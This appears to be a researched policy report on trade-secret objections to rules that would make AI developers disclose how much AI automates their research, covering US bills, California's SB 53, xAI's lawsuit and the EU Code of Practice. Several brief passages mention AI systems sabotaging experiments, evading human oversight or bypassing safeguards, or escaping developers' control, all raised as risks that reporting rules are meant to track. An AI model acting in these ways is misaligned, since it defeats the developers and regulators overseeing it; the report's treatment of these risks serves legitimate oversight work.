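# Industry objections that disclosing AI research automation harms competition and trade secrets

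## What would companies have to disclose about AI doing their research?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI research and development, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, already do this, and do more of it as their models improve. Policy groups and some lawmakers in the United States want these companies to report how far the automation has gone. Trade groups and some of the companies have fought other AI disclosure rules, arguing that the information is commercially sensitive and could reach competitors or foreign adversaries. The strength of that objection to reporting on research automation depends a good deal on what a company would have to disclose and who could read it.

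*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of AI doing a company's research work. An employee of a frontier developer was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. Each environment is a practice task with automatic scoring, such as a broken piece of software with tests that pass once the model has fixed it. A model in training attempts many such tasks, and the developer's software uses the scores to adjust it, so one generation of AI was writing the exercises used to train the next. The employee described this at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.

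Deciding what counts as automation is harder than the example suggests. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research, including safety research, into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. They count any use of AI to carry out part of that sequence as automation. Toner and colleagues define the field as work that improves what AI systems can do, which includes chip design and would seem to exclude some safety research.

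Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline should count as self-improvement, and whether the answer changes if the agent also runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, raises this against proposals to pause or ban self-improving AI, because the definition determines what they would cover. A reporting rule can use a less precise definition, since a company can give a separate figure for each kind of work. But if two companies sort their work differently, nobody can compare their figures.

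### What the reports would contain

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, five of which give a fair idea of the range. "Compute" means computing power, and "inference" means running a trained model.

| Metric | How a company would compute it | What it describes | Sensitivity, as Chan and colleagues rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff views on productivity | Survey researchers, by type of task, on their percentage speed-up or hours saved per week | Productivity | Low |
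| Researcher time allocation | Use software to sort on-screen activity into categories, then take the mean and median share of time in each | Internal use | Low to moderate |
| Compute distribution | Add up the computing operations spent on training, experiments, internal inference, service to customers and so on | Internal use | High |
| Capital share | Divide compute costs for research by total research spending, and multiply by 100 | Internal use, indirectly | Moderate |
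| AI permission lists | List the actions that AI systems may take, with the human approval that each one needs | Rules for internal use | Moderate to high |

The thousand training environments would show up differently in each row. The employee would presumably report a large speed-up on that task. His logged hours would shift from writing code to prompting the tools and checking their output, while the tools' own work would count as internal inference. The permission list would show whether a tool may add an environment to a training run without human sign-off. The capital share might not change unless the company later hired fewer engineers.

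The last metric, capital share, can rise for reasons other than automation. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion of its $4 billion research budget on compute, giving it a capital share of 75%. If it cuts $200 million of payroll and spends the money on running AI agents, the share rises to 80%. But the share also rises if the company keeps all its staff and buys a bigger training run, or if chips become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the metric alongside the compute distribution, which separates inference from training.

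Of the five, only the staff survey measures productivity directly, and it collects opinions. Researchers may overrate a tool because it is new, or underrate it once they are used to it. The other four cover how a company uses its own models internally, including models it has not released. A company could use AI heavily and gain little speed, so figures on use and figures on productivity are poor substitutes for each other.

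Toner and colleagues add indicators that would give outsiders more information. One is the ratio of compute spent on human-designed experiments to compute spent on AI-designed ones, which would give some indication of how far management trusts the AI's research judgment. Another is the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it has released. They mark this gap as especially feasible to collect now. Its commercial value is also the easiest to see, because a company that reports a wide gap tells competitors that a stronger product may be on the way.

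The sensitivity ratings in the table are judgments about what an outsider could infer, and they mix different kinds of harm. Chan and colleagues rate the compute distribution high because it shows a company's research productivity and its resources relative to competitors. They rate a count of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, for example by sabotaging experiments, moderate to high because publicity could undermine confidence in the company's products and expose specific vulnerabilities. Losing customers' confidence would harm the company without teaching a rival how to catch up.

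The figures might not be accurate, either. Companies would collect most of them internally, and Chan and colleagues warn that a developer might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Many of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened.

### Who would see the figures

A company can publish a figure for anyone to read, including rivals, or file it confidentially with a government agency that withholds it from the public. Disclosure can also combine the two, with every company filing confidentially and the agency publishing only an industry total or average.

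An industry total can reveal individual companies' figures when few companies report. If two developers file and the agency publishes the sum, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. With three, each learns the sum of the other two, and if one has published its own figure, the remaining two can work out each other's. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an agency would have to consider this risk before publishing even an average.

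Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. Their candidates for reporting include the compute distribution and the capital share. Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier option in which the government gets detailed information and the public gets something more general. They also report a worry that a strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what companies disclose, whereas some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of what companies already tell agencies informally.

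Other advocates lean toward publication. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that frontier developers and industry bodies publicly share information on trends and risks in automation. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a similar proposal but adds that some particularly sensitive information might be suitable only for the US government. Advocates of disclosure therefore disagree about how much should be made public, which is the issue that matters most to opponents.

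### What counts as a trade secret

US law protects information as a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and California's statute both use versions of this test.

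A trade secret doesn't have to be an invention. The federal definition covers financial, business and economic information as well as scientific and technical information, so it can include far more than algorithms and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). A cost breakdown can qualify, and so can a record of failed experiments, since a rival who knows that an expensive approach doesn't work can avoid paying to try it. On this reading, a developer can reasonably argue that its compute distribution is a trade secret if it guards the figure and a competitor could use it in planning.

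The same test also limits what companies can claim as a trade secret. Chan and colleagues point out that outsiders can gather some information on research headcount from LinkedIn. A company will struggle to call a number secret if anyone can assemble it from public profiles. Embarrassing information doesn't qualify either, unless secrecy gives it economic value. Trade secret status mainly affects what an agency may publish, and it does not generally excuse a company from filing.

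### What has been proposed in the United States

The most detailed plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on research automation and to notify the government within four business days of discovering a material change. These requirements are modeled on the rules for public companies, which file quarterly accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission and a separate notice when something important happens in between. They would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

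Each filing would be based on measures that an auditor can check, most importantly the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, would only supplement these. Developers would also report what share of the AI's output a human examined. If the employee with the thousand environments had looked through fifty of them, that share would be 5%. A further test is whether supervisors have the time and information to check the work properly, and whether they can step in before the output is used more widely.

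Very little of this would become public. The government would publish an annual aggregate report, and developers would have to release summaries for only one of the four categories, the one covering safety, evaluation and oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers that category less commercially sensitive than the rest and more useful to the public. For everything else, the group relies on exemptions for trade secrets and confidential commercial and financial information in the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which anyone can request federal records. Under the blueprint, no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, which partly addresses the concern that companies would understate their automation. But a regulator would set the measurement rules, and much of the dispute over what is sensitive would shift to that process.

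In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied organizations called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a disclosure framework that would give the federal government more insight into AI's role in developing new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Major developers would have to report any use of their own AI in building its successors, and the extent of that use, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026).

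Much of the activity in Washington has instead concerned incidents, in bills such as the AI Incident Reporting Act. A June 25 House bill would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). PYMNTS says the incidents reportable under such legislation include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, and unauthorized access to model weights. According to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026), a White House task force declared in October that companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, but its statement specified no penalties.

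Incident-reporting rules can cover internal models, and they overlap with the count of subversion attempts that Chan and colleagues propose. They would still miss most research automation, because most of it is ordinary work in which nothing goes wrong, such as building training environments that function as intended.

Broader transparency bills come somewhat closer. Under the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of March 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would set standards for what developers tell the agency and what they tell the public. Those disclosures would include a summary of training data and an account of how the model is trained (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They could also cover training material written by AI, depending on how the FTC drafted the rule. In September, Gold (2026) reported on a Senate measure that would also put the FTC in charge of enforcing disclosure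 by certain AI companies.

In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* likened the draft's transparency rules to those of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, also addresses internal models.

### The trade groups

Three associations have led much of the industry's opposition to disclosure rules in California. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta have all backed Chamber of Progress, which was founded by a former Google lobbyist and describes itself as center-left. The same four companies have belonged to TechNet, a network of technology executives that lobbies in Washington and in state capitals, and to the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which dates from 1972 and is the oldest of the three. Because the groups share so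 many members, letters from all three are weaker evidence of broad agreement than they might seem, and some member companies may not share their group's position.

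## What did the trade groups object to in California, and how has the law responded?

Concern about trade secrets was a minor objection to California's first major frontier AI bill, SB 1047, and a larger one to its second, SB 53. SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's narrower replacement, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and relies mainly on disclosure.

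### SB 1047 and the letters of 2024

SB 1047 would have given the public and the state attorney general access to redacted records, and the attorney general could have asked for the full versions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing on the later bill. Companies could therefore have used redactions to keep trade secrets from their rivals, but they could not have withheld those secrets from the state.

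None of this would have measured AI research automation. The closest provision, in an April 2024 version, required developers to explain in their safety protocols how their testing addressed the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous model.

Chamber of Progress (2024) opposed SB 1047 early, arguing in a March letter that developers could not certify a model as safe before training it because nobody knows at that stage what the model will be able to do. The group also objected to making developers answer for changes that third parties might make later. It argued that the bill would limit competition by treating existing models, and models built on them, more leniently than new ones, which would protect the largest companies from startups. None of these objections concerned secrecy or gave a reason to think that disclosure would help a rival catch up.

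Two months later, ten business associations did raise secrecy, including CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which lobbies for businesses across the state. Most of their objections concerned vague standards, liability and penalties. But the bill then would have created a new state division to oversee frontier models, and the associations wanted assurances about how it would transmit and store what developers sent. They thought it would be much more secure for developers to keep the documents themselves than for California to hold proprietary information. This objection applies to confidential filings as well as to publication. Letting state inspectors read the records at a company's offices might satisfy it, but requiring regular reports to an agency would not.

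By August, opponents were again emphasizing cost. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) quotes a letter to the governor from a coalition that included NetChoice and the R Street Institute. The signatories called the harms the bill addressed theoretical, and contrasted them with compliance costs and uncertainty about which models it covered. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not base the veto on secrecy either.

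### What changed in SB 53

SB 53 came closer to research automation because it covered models that companies use internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis from July, describes a version that would have required large developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers could have redacted trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they would have had to describe and justify each redaction as far as they could without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

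Under that version, a developer with thousands of AI agents doing research might have had to publish its assessment of whether the agents could escape its control, but would not have had to disclose how much of the research they did.

Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet took an "oppose unless amended" position, meaning they wanted changes and might drop their opposition if they got them. The secrecy arguments on record come from those three and the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, not from Chamber of Progress.

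In an August 2025 letter, the Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that published safety protocols could give bad actors a roadmap for misuse. Its trade-secret objection was to a different provision, which would have required outside audits from 2030. It argued that auditors often need confidential business information and that the bill did not protect this information in the summary an auditor would have to submit. The group did not single out the assessments of internal use.

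Wiener heavily amended the bill on September 5. The committee's analysis describes the changes as a response to the opposition's concerns, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after industry lobbying.

| Provision | Before the September amendments | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Published by the developer, with redactions | Summaries filed in confidence with the Office of Emergency Services |
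| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Revenue above which the heavier duties apply | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Some of these changes match specific complaints. The Business Software Alliance had pointed out that a developer would have to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to model weights, even if the employee changed nothing. The final wording does not require such a report.

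### The joint letter

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet welcomed the amendments but wanted further changes. Their joint letter, which the committee's September analysis quotes at length, is the most direct statement of the secrecy objection in the California record. Because the letter is about a confidential filing, it is also the best guide to how these groups might respond to confidential reports on research automation.

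The trade groups first objected that a summary every three months was unnecessary. This part of their objection is weak because the bill already let a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it notified the Office of Emergency Services in writing.

The trade groups' security argument is better. They wrote that the office would have to protect the summaries from cybercriminals, foreign adversaries and other bad actors, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the rules could make people less safe. The bill they criticized did limit access to staff with a specific need to know and require the office to guard against unauthorized access. But a legal duty to protect a file doesn't stop a competent hacker, and a collection of risk assessments from several frontier developers would be an attractive target. This seems a good reason to keep the summaries short and spend money on securing them,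 but a weaker reason to have none, particularly since the developers hold the more detailed originals and are targets themselves.

The groups also cited the expert working group that Newsom had convened after his veto. In the passage they quoted, the experts advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities, and said that whoever could fix them should be notified before they were disclosed more widely. That advice supports redacting a public report, but it is hardly an argument against sending a state office a confidential summary. In the same report, the experts also called for oversight of internal testing and safety controls.

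Their last point on secrecy was that they preferred a law with no duty to disclose secrets or other confidential information over one that made developers justify their redactions. Suppose a developer has a new method for checking the work of its AI researchers. Under SB 53, it can cut the method from its published safety framework, but readers will see that something is missing and get some explanation. Under the groups' alternative, the developer could leave the method out without telling anyone. This would save some drafting and avoid giving rivals a hint about where to look, but outsiders could not tell how much the company had withheld.

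In the letter, the groups also cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small company that can build a powerful model, to argue that a revenue threshold lets risky developers escape the bill. They did not present DeepSeek as a possible recipient of American secrets.

### The law as enacted

The final law kept both the internal-use summary and the duty to justify redactions. *SB 53* also exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can request state documents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on safety incidents, in anonymized and aggregated form, but SB 53 requires no similar report on the internal-use summaries. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public cannot read the results of those assessments.

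Anthropic supported this version. In a letter that the committee also quotes, it said the requirements, including the confidential summaries, would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did. It also cited competition as a reason for disclosure, arguing that without a common rule, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. A company that already publishes a lot has an interest in making its rivals do the same, and Anthropic was endorsing confidential summaries, not the earlier plan to publish the assessments. Still, its support makes it hard to argue that no frontier developer could accept the filings.

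Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't easily judge how well they have worked. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, calls SB 53 a critical first step but concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies a new challenge for the state in recursive self-improvement, which it describes as AI fully automating AI research and development.

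Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that the law had not covered a hack involving OpenAI's AI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. The law's final definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurts nobody can easily fall outside it.

### Who checks the redactions?

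While the trade groups thought SB 53 protected trade secrets too little, Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, thinks that it and similar bills protect them too much. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), Hattingh points out that the developer decides what to redact and that the bills provide no way to challenge that decision. Bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois at least let the attorney general ask for the unredacted document. SB 53 did not, although SB 1047, another California bill, would have.

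Hattingh describes two ways redaction could go wrong. A company could redact something that isn't a trade secret, knowing that courts usually settle such questions only when somebody sues. Or a legitimate redaction could still leave the public unable to understand the risk. For example, if a developer invents an efficient safety test that rivals could copy once they knew the basic idea, it might have to remove the whole test from its public framework.

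Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception to address the second problem. A developer could not withhold information as a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still withhold the same information on security grounds. For the first problem, Hattingh proposes that the attorney general receive the redactions and the company's reasons for them. The attorney general could then contest the redactions after letting the company respond and suggest another way to disclose the information. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already allow challenges of this kind.

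These proposals, like SB 53's redaction clause, concern published documents, so they would do little for the internal-use summaries, which the public never sees. A developer writes its own summary and can leave out a sensitive detail without marking a redaction, so a state official may not know what to ask for.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

A company can also have constitutional grounds for objecting to publication. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property.

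Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides in order to register them, and a 1978 law allowed the agency to release some of the data. The Court held that publishing data filed between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because the law then had promised confidentiality and so gave Monsanto a reasonable investment-backed expectation of secrecy. Publishing data filed after the 1978 law could not be a taking, because Monsanto filed them knowing that the agency might publish them. Even for the earlier data, the Court did not block the law and left Monsanto to seek compensation.

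A later ruling gave companies more protection. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them where this could reduce risks to public health. In 2002 the federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled for Philip Morris and invalidated the law. Hattingh explains that the state had never explicitly promised secrecy, but the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from the long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. The decision doesn't bind federal courts in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, but it shows that a company's claim can be stronger when the government has long let it keep the information secret.

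This is why Hattingh wants the public-interest exception in place early. The same reasoning would apply to research automation. If California decided to publish the internal-use summaries it had already received, developers could point to SB 53's promise of confidentiality, much as Monsanto did. A new law that covered only future reports and did not guarantee confidentiality would be easier to defend. Confidential reports raise much less of a constitutional problem in either case, because competitors can't see the information as long as the agency protects it.

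### xAI's suit

A court is now considering similar arguments about AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether they used synthetic data, which can include text written by another model. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its property, compelled it to speak and was too vague. xAI claimed in its motion to block the law that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies like it build their models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

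xAI makes two versions of the property claim, which Hattingh (2026) considers separately in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. The first is that the state is appropriating its secrets outright. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won on that theory over a trade secret. The second, more conventional claim is that the regulation interferes with the secrets so heavily that it amounts to a taking. To decide the second claim, a court weighs the economic damage to the company, the law's public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it developed the information.

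Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do much damage. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule it uses, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries. But Hattingh says some points favor xAI. The public's need for this information is less obvious than its need to know, say, the ingredients in food, and reports to a regulator might meet part of that need. The law also covers models released since 2022, and companies can't undo those releases.

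On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement of the law against xAI while the case continued. He found the company's property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* adds that xAI had offered no proof of unique datasets, specific sizes or proprietary processes that disclosure would destroy, and that it could still sue for compensation if a taking occurred later.

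xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief in favor of transparency laws (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), xAI argued in its reply that naming even some of its sources could show competitors which data to gather for their own models. California's lawyers answered that the company had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28. The duty to publish remains in force meanwhile, and the district court has paused its proceedings.

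If Bernal's approach survives, a developer that wants to block a public report on research automation will have to explain which figure is secret and what a competitor could do with it. That may be easier than it was for xAI. A general statement that a company filters its data reveals little, but the share of compute it uses for AI-run experiments is a specific number that could itself be secret. Hattingh expects SB 53 to be safer from such a suit than AB 2013 because SB 53 exempts trade secrets and targets catastrophic harm.

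California may soon have to decide how far to extend that protection. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In October, Anthropic told Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). Newsom has signed two laws on independent AI assessors, a year after the legislature dropped audits from SB 53.

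In November his administration went further and recommended mandatory outside oversight, transparency into automated AI research, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators take up the transparency proposal, they will have to decide before the first reports arrive what confidentiality to promise developers, because under *Monsanto* that promise could be expensive to take back.

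## Why did Meta refuse to sign the EU code, and did secrecy play a part?

The European Union already receives some of the information that California may soon ask for, and it promises developers confidentiality in return. It does this partly through a Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025 but did not give secrecy as a reason. Google signed it despite complaining about trade secrets.

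### What the Code is and why a company might sign

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Code, which the European Commission released on July 10, 2025, offers one way to meet those duties. It has three chapters, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to every provider, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

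Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*. Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes the Commission's explanation that signing will reduce paperwork and give companies more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and can expect more inspections, Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. But under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the law.

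### What a signatory must report about research automation

The Safety and Security chapter explicitly covers AI research automation. Before releasing a model, a developer must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. The report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline the techniques the developer intends to use to improve the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems.

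The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Every signatory must also assess the risk that humans lose control of a model, which, according to the chapter, could happen if a model autonomously creates or improves other models.

Suppose the employee who generated a thousand training environments had used a model that the Code covers. His company would have to tell the AI Office that it used the model to help train others, but not how many environments the model built or how much compute this took. The Code requires a description but sets no metric, so the AI Office might struggle to compare two companies' answers or track one company's progress from year to year.

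Some of the other contents look more sensitive. Developers must tell the AI Office about material changes in the risks from AI. The Code's examples include new architectures that are much more efficient, and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. (A scaling law relates a model's performance to inputs such as compute or data.) Developers also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. A rival would probably learn more from these disclosures than from most of the automation metrics that Chan and colleagues propose.

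The main gap is that the Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers may not have to submit one for that model. The Code does require lighter testing throughout development, and the six-month outlook could give the AI Office a hint of what the company is using internally. SB 53's internal-use summary does not depend on a model's release.

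### How the Code protects secrets

A signatory must give the AI Office its full Model Report and risk management framework, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The framework is due within five business days of the company approving it. Signatories publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information first.

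Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets, including source code, to request only the information it strictly needs, and to keep that information secure. A breach is still possible, so the trade groups' worry about California's collection of summaries also applies to the AI Office, and more strongly, because the Model Reports contain more than the summaries do.

The arrangement partly solves the redaction problem that Hattingh identified in California, because the AI Office has the full text and can compare it with the public summary.

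The Transparency chapter similarly separates information by recipient. Its form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model, according to *A quick insight* by the law firm Magnusson. The form covers where training data came from and how the developer processed it, and Magnusson writes that at first glance such a form poses obvious risks to trade secrets. Marking who receives each item should reduce those risks.

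### Meta's reasons

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal in a short LinkedIn post on July 18, 2025. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and gave three reasons, which Kroet quotes. He said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers, that it included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and that this overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

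Kaplan cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Siemens and SAP, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. The post does not mention trade secrets or research automation.

Kaplan didn't say which measures went too far, so secrecy could have been one of Meta's unstated reasons. Other opponents were more specific, and they mostly objected to other things. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement published the day the Code was released, objected to outside evaluations of models, procedures for handling copyright complaints, and rules for search engines. It doesn't mention trade secrets, although CCIA Europe is the European arm of the trade group that had asked California for a law with no duty to disclose secrets. Meta has been a member of that group.

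Industry groups had also complained about legal uncertainty before. In May, CCIA Europe and the Business Software Alliance signed a joint industry statement, published by EuroISPA (2025), warning that without changes the Code could create legal uncertainty and deter companies from signing.

CCIA Europe also argued that companies which signed would be at a competitive disadvantage to those which didn't. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, so any disadvantage depends on how much the Code demands beyond the Act and how strictly the Commission treats companies that don't sign.

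Meta did raise secrecy three months after its refusal, in a submission on simplifying EU digital law. Meta (2025) asked the Commission to remove the Act's rules on general-purpose models altogether, mainly arguing that they were costly and poorly targeted. It argued, for example, that training compute is a bad measure of risk, because a huge translation model may be harmless while a small model built for influence operations is not. It said compliance costs millions of euros per model release and requires tens of full-time technical staff.

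In that longer argument, Meta wrote that documentation might "expose proprietary architectures and optimisation techniques". It also complained that the Commission's template for summarizing training data required commercially sensitive information.

The complaint about technical documentation is weaker than the one about the training-data summary. Providers give the documentation to the AI Office on request and to companies building on the model, under rules that protect trade secrets, and rivals have no general right to read it. Meta has also released the weights of many of its models, and anyone who downloads them can study the architecture, though not the training methods. The training-data summary is public, and the complaint about it resembles xAI's in California. Neither complaint is about research automation, and neither is good evidence of why Meta refused to sign the Code in July.

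### Google's objection, and what the signatures mean

Google had been making the secrecy argument since the drafting stage. *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (Lobbyregister, 2025), an entry in Germany's register of lobbyists, records that Google's German subsidiary sent the finance ministry a two-page paper on February 17, 2025. The paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, argued that the second draft of the code could expose trade secrets and create security risks. Its examples were exact parameter counts, details of training infrastructure and energy use, and the terms of data licensing agreements. It also warned that mandatory outside risk assessments might expose intellectual property.

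Google's paper did not discuss research automation, but it proposed that developers report bands or categories instead of precise counts. A developer could likewise report that AI-run experiments use between 25% and 50% of its research compute, and rivals would learn less from that than from an exact figure. But the share could then rise from 26% to 49% without any change in the report.

The final text was easier on developers. The Business Software Alliance credited it with better protection for trade secrets and proprietary information (BSA, 2025). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, also said that model providers had "obtained important concessions" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

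Google still had concerns when it announced on July 30 that it would sign. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could discourage the development of models in Europe, Euronews (2025) reported. He gave the same warning about departures from EU copyright law and steps that slow approvals, but did not name a requirement that would expose a secret.

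Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers research automation and requires unredacted reports. It therefore had to show in some other way that it met the Act's transparency and copyright duties. A few months later, xAI sued California over a duty to publish information about its training data. Its objections to the rest of the Code were not only about secrecy, but it was at least willing to send a regulator a confidential account of how it uses its models.

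The signatures are decent evidence that most frontier developers can tolerate confidential reports of this kind, but weaker evidence that the reports do them little harm. Developers that didn't sign would still have to comply with the same Act and hand over documents, without the Code's guidance, and no large developer wants to lose the European market. The companies also agreed to give general descriptions of their research automation. A quarterly figure for the compute used for autonomous research, which Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, would be harder to accept.

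### What the Commission can demand from Meta now

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025, such as Meta's Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model through an interface or by accessing its source code. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

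These powers apply whether or not a company signed. The differences are mostly in what it has to volunteer.

| | Signed the Safety and Security chapter | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing systemic risk | Required | Required |
| Reporting to the AI Office | Full Model Report by release, with later updates | Documents and information on request |
| Explaining how a model helps develop others | Part of every Model Report | Only if the Commission asks, and needs the answer to assess compliance |
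| Publishing a summary of the risk assessment | Where necessary, minus sensitive commercial information | Not required |
| Publishing a summary of training data | Required by the Act | Required by the Act |

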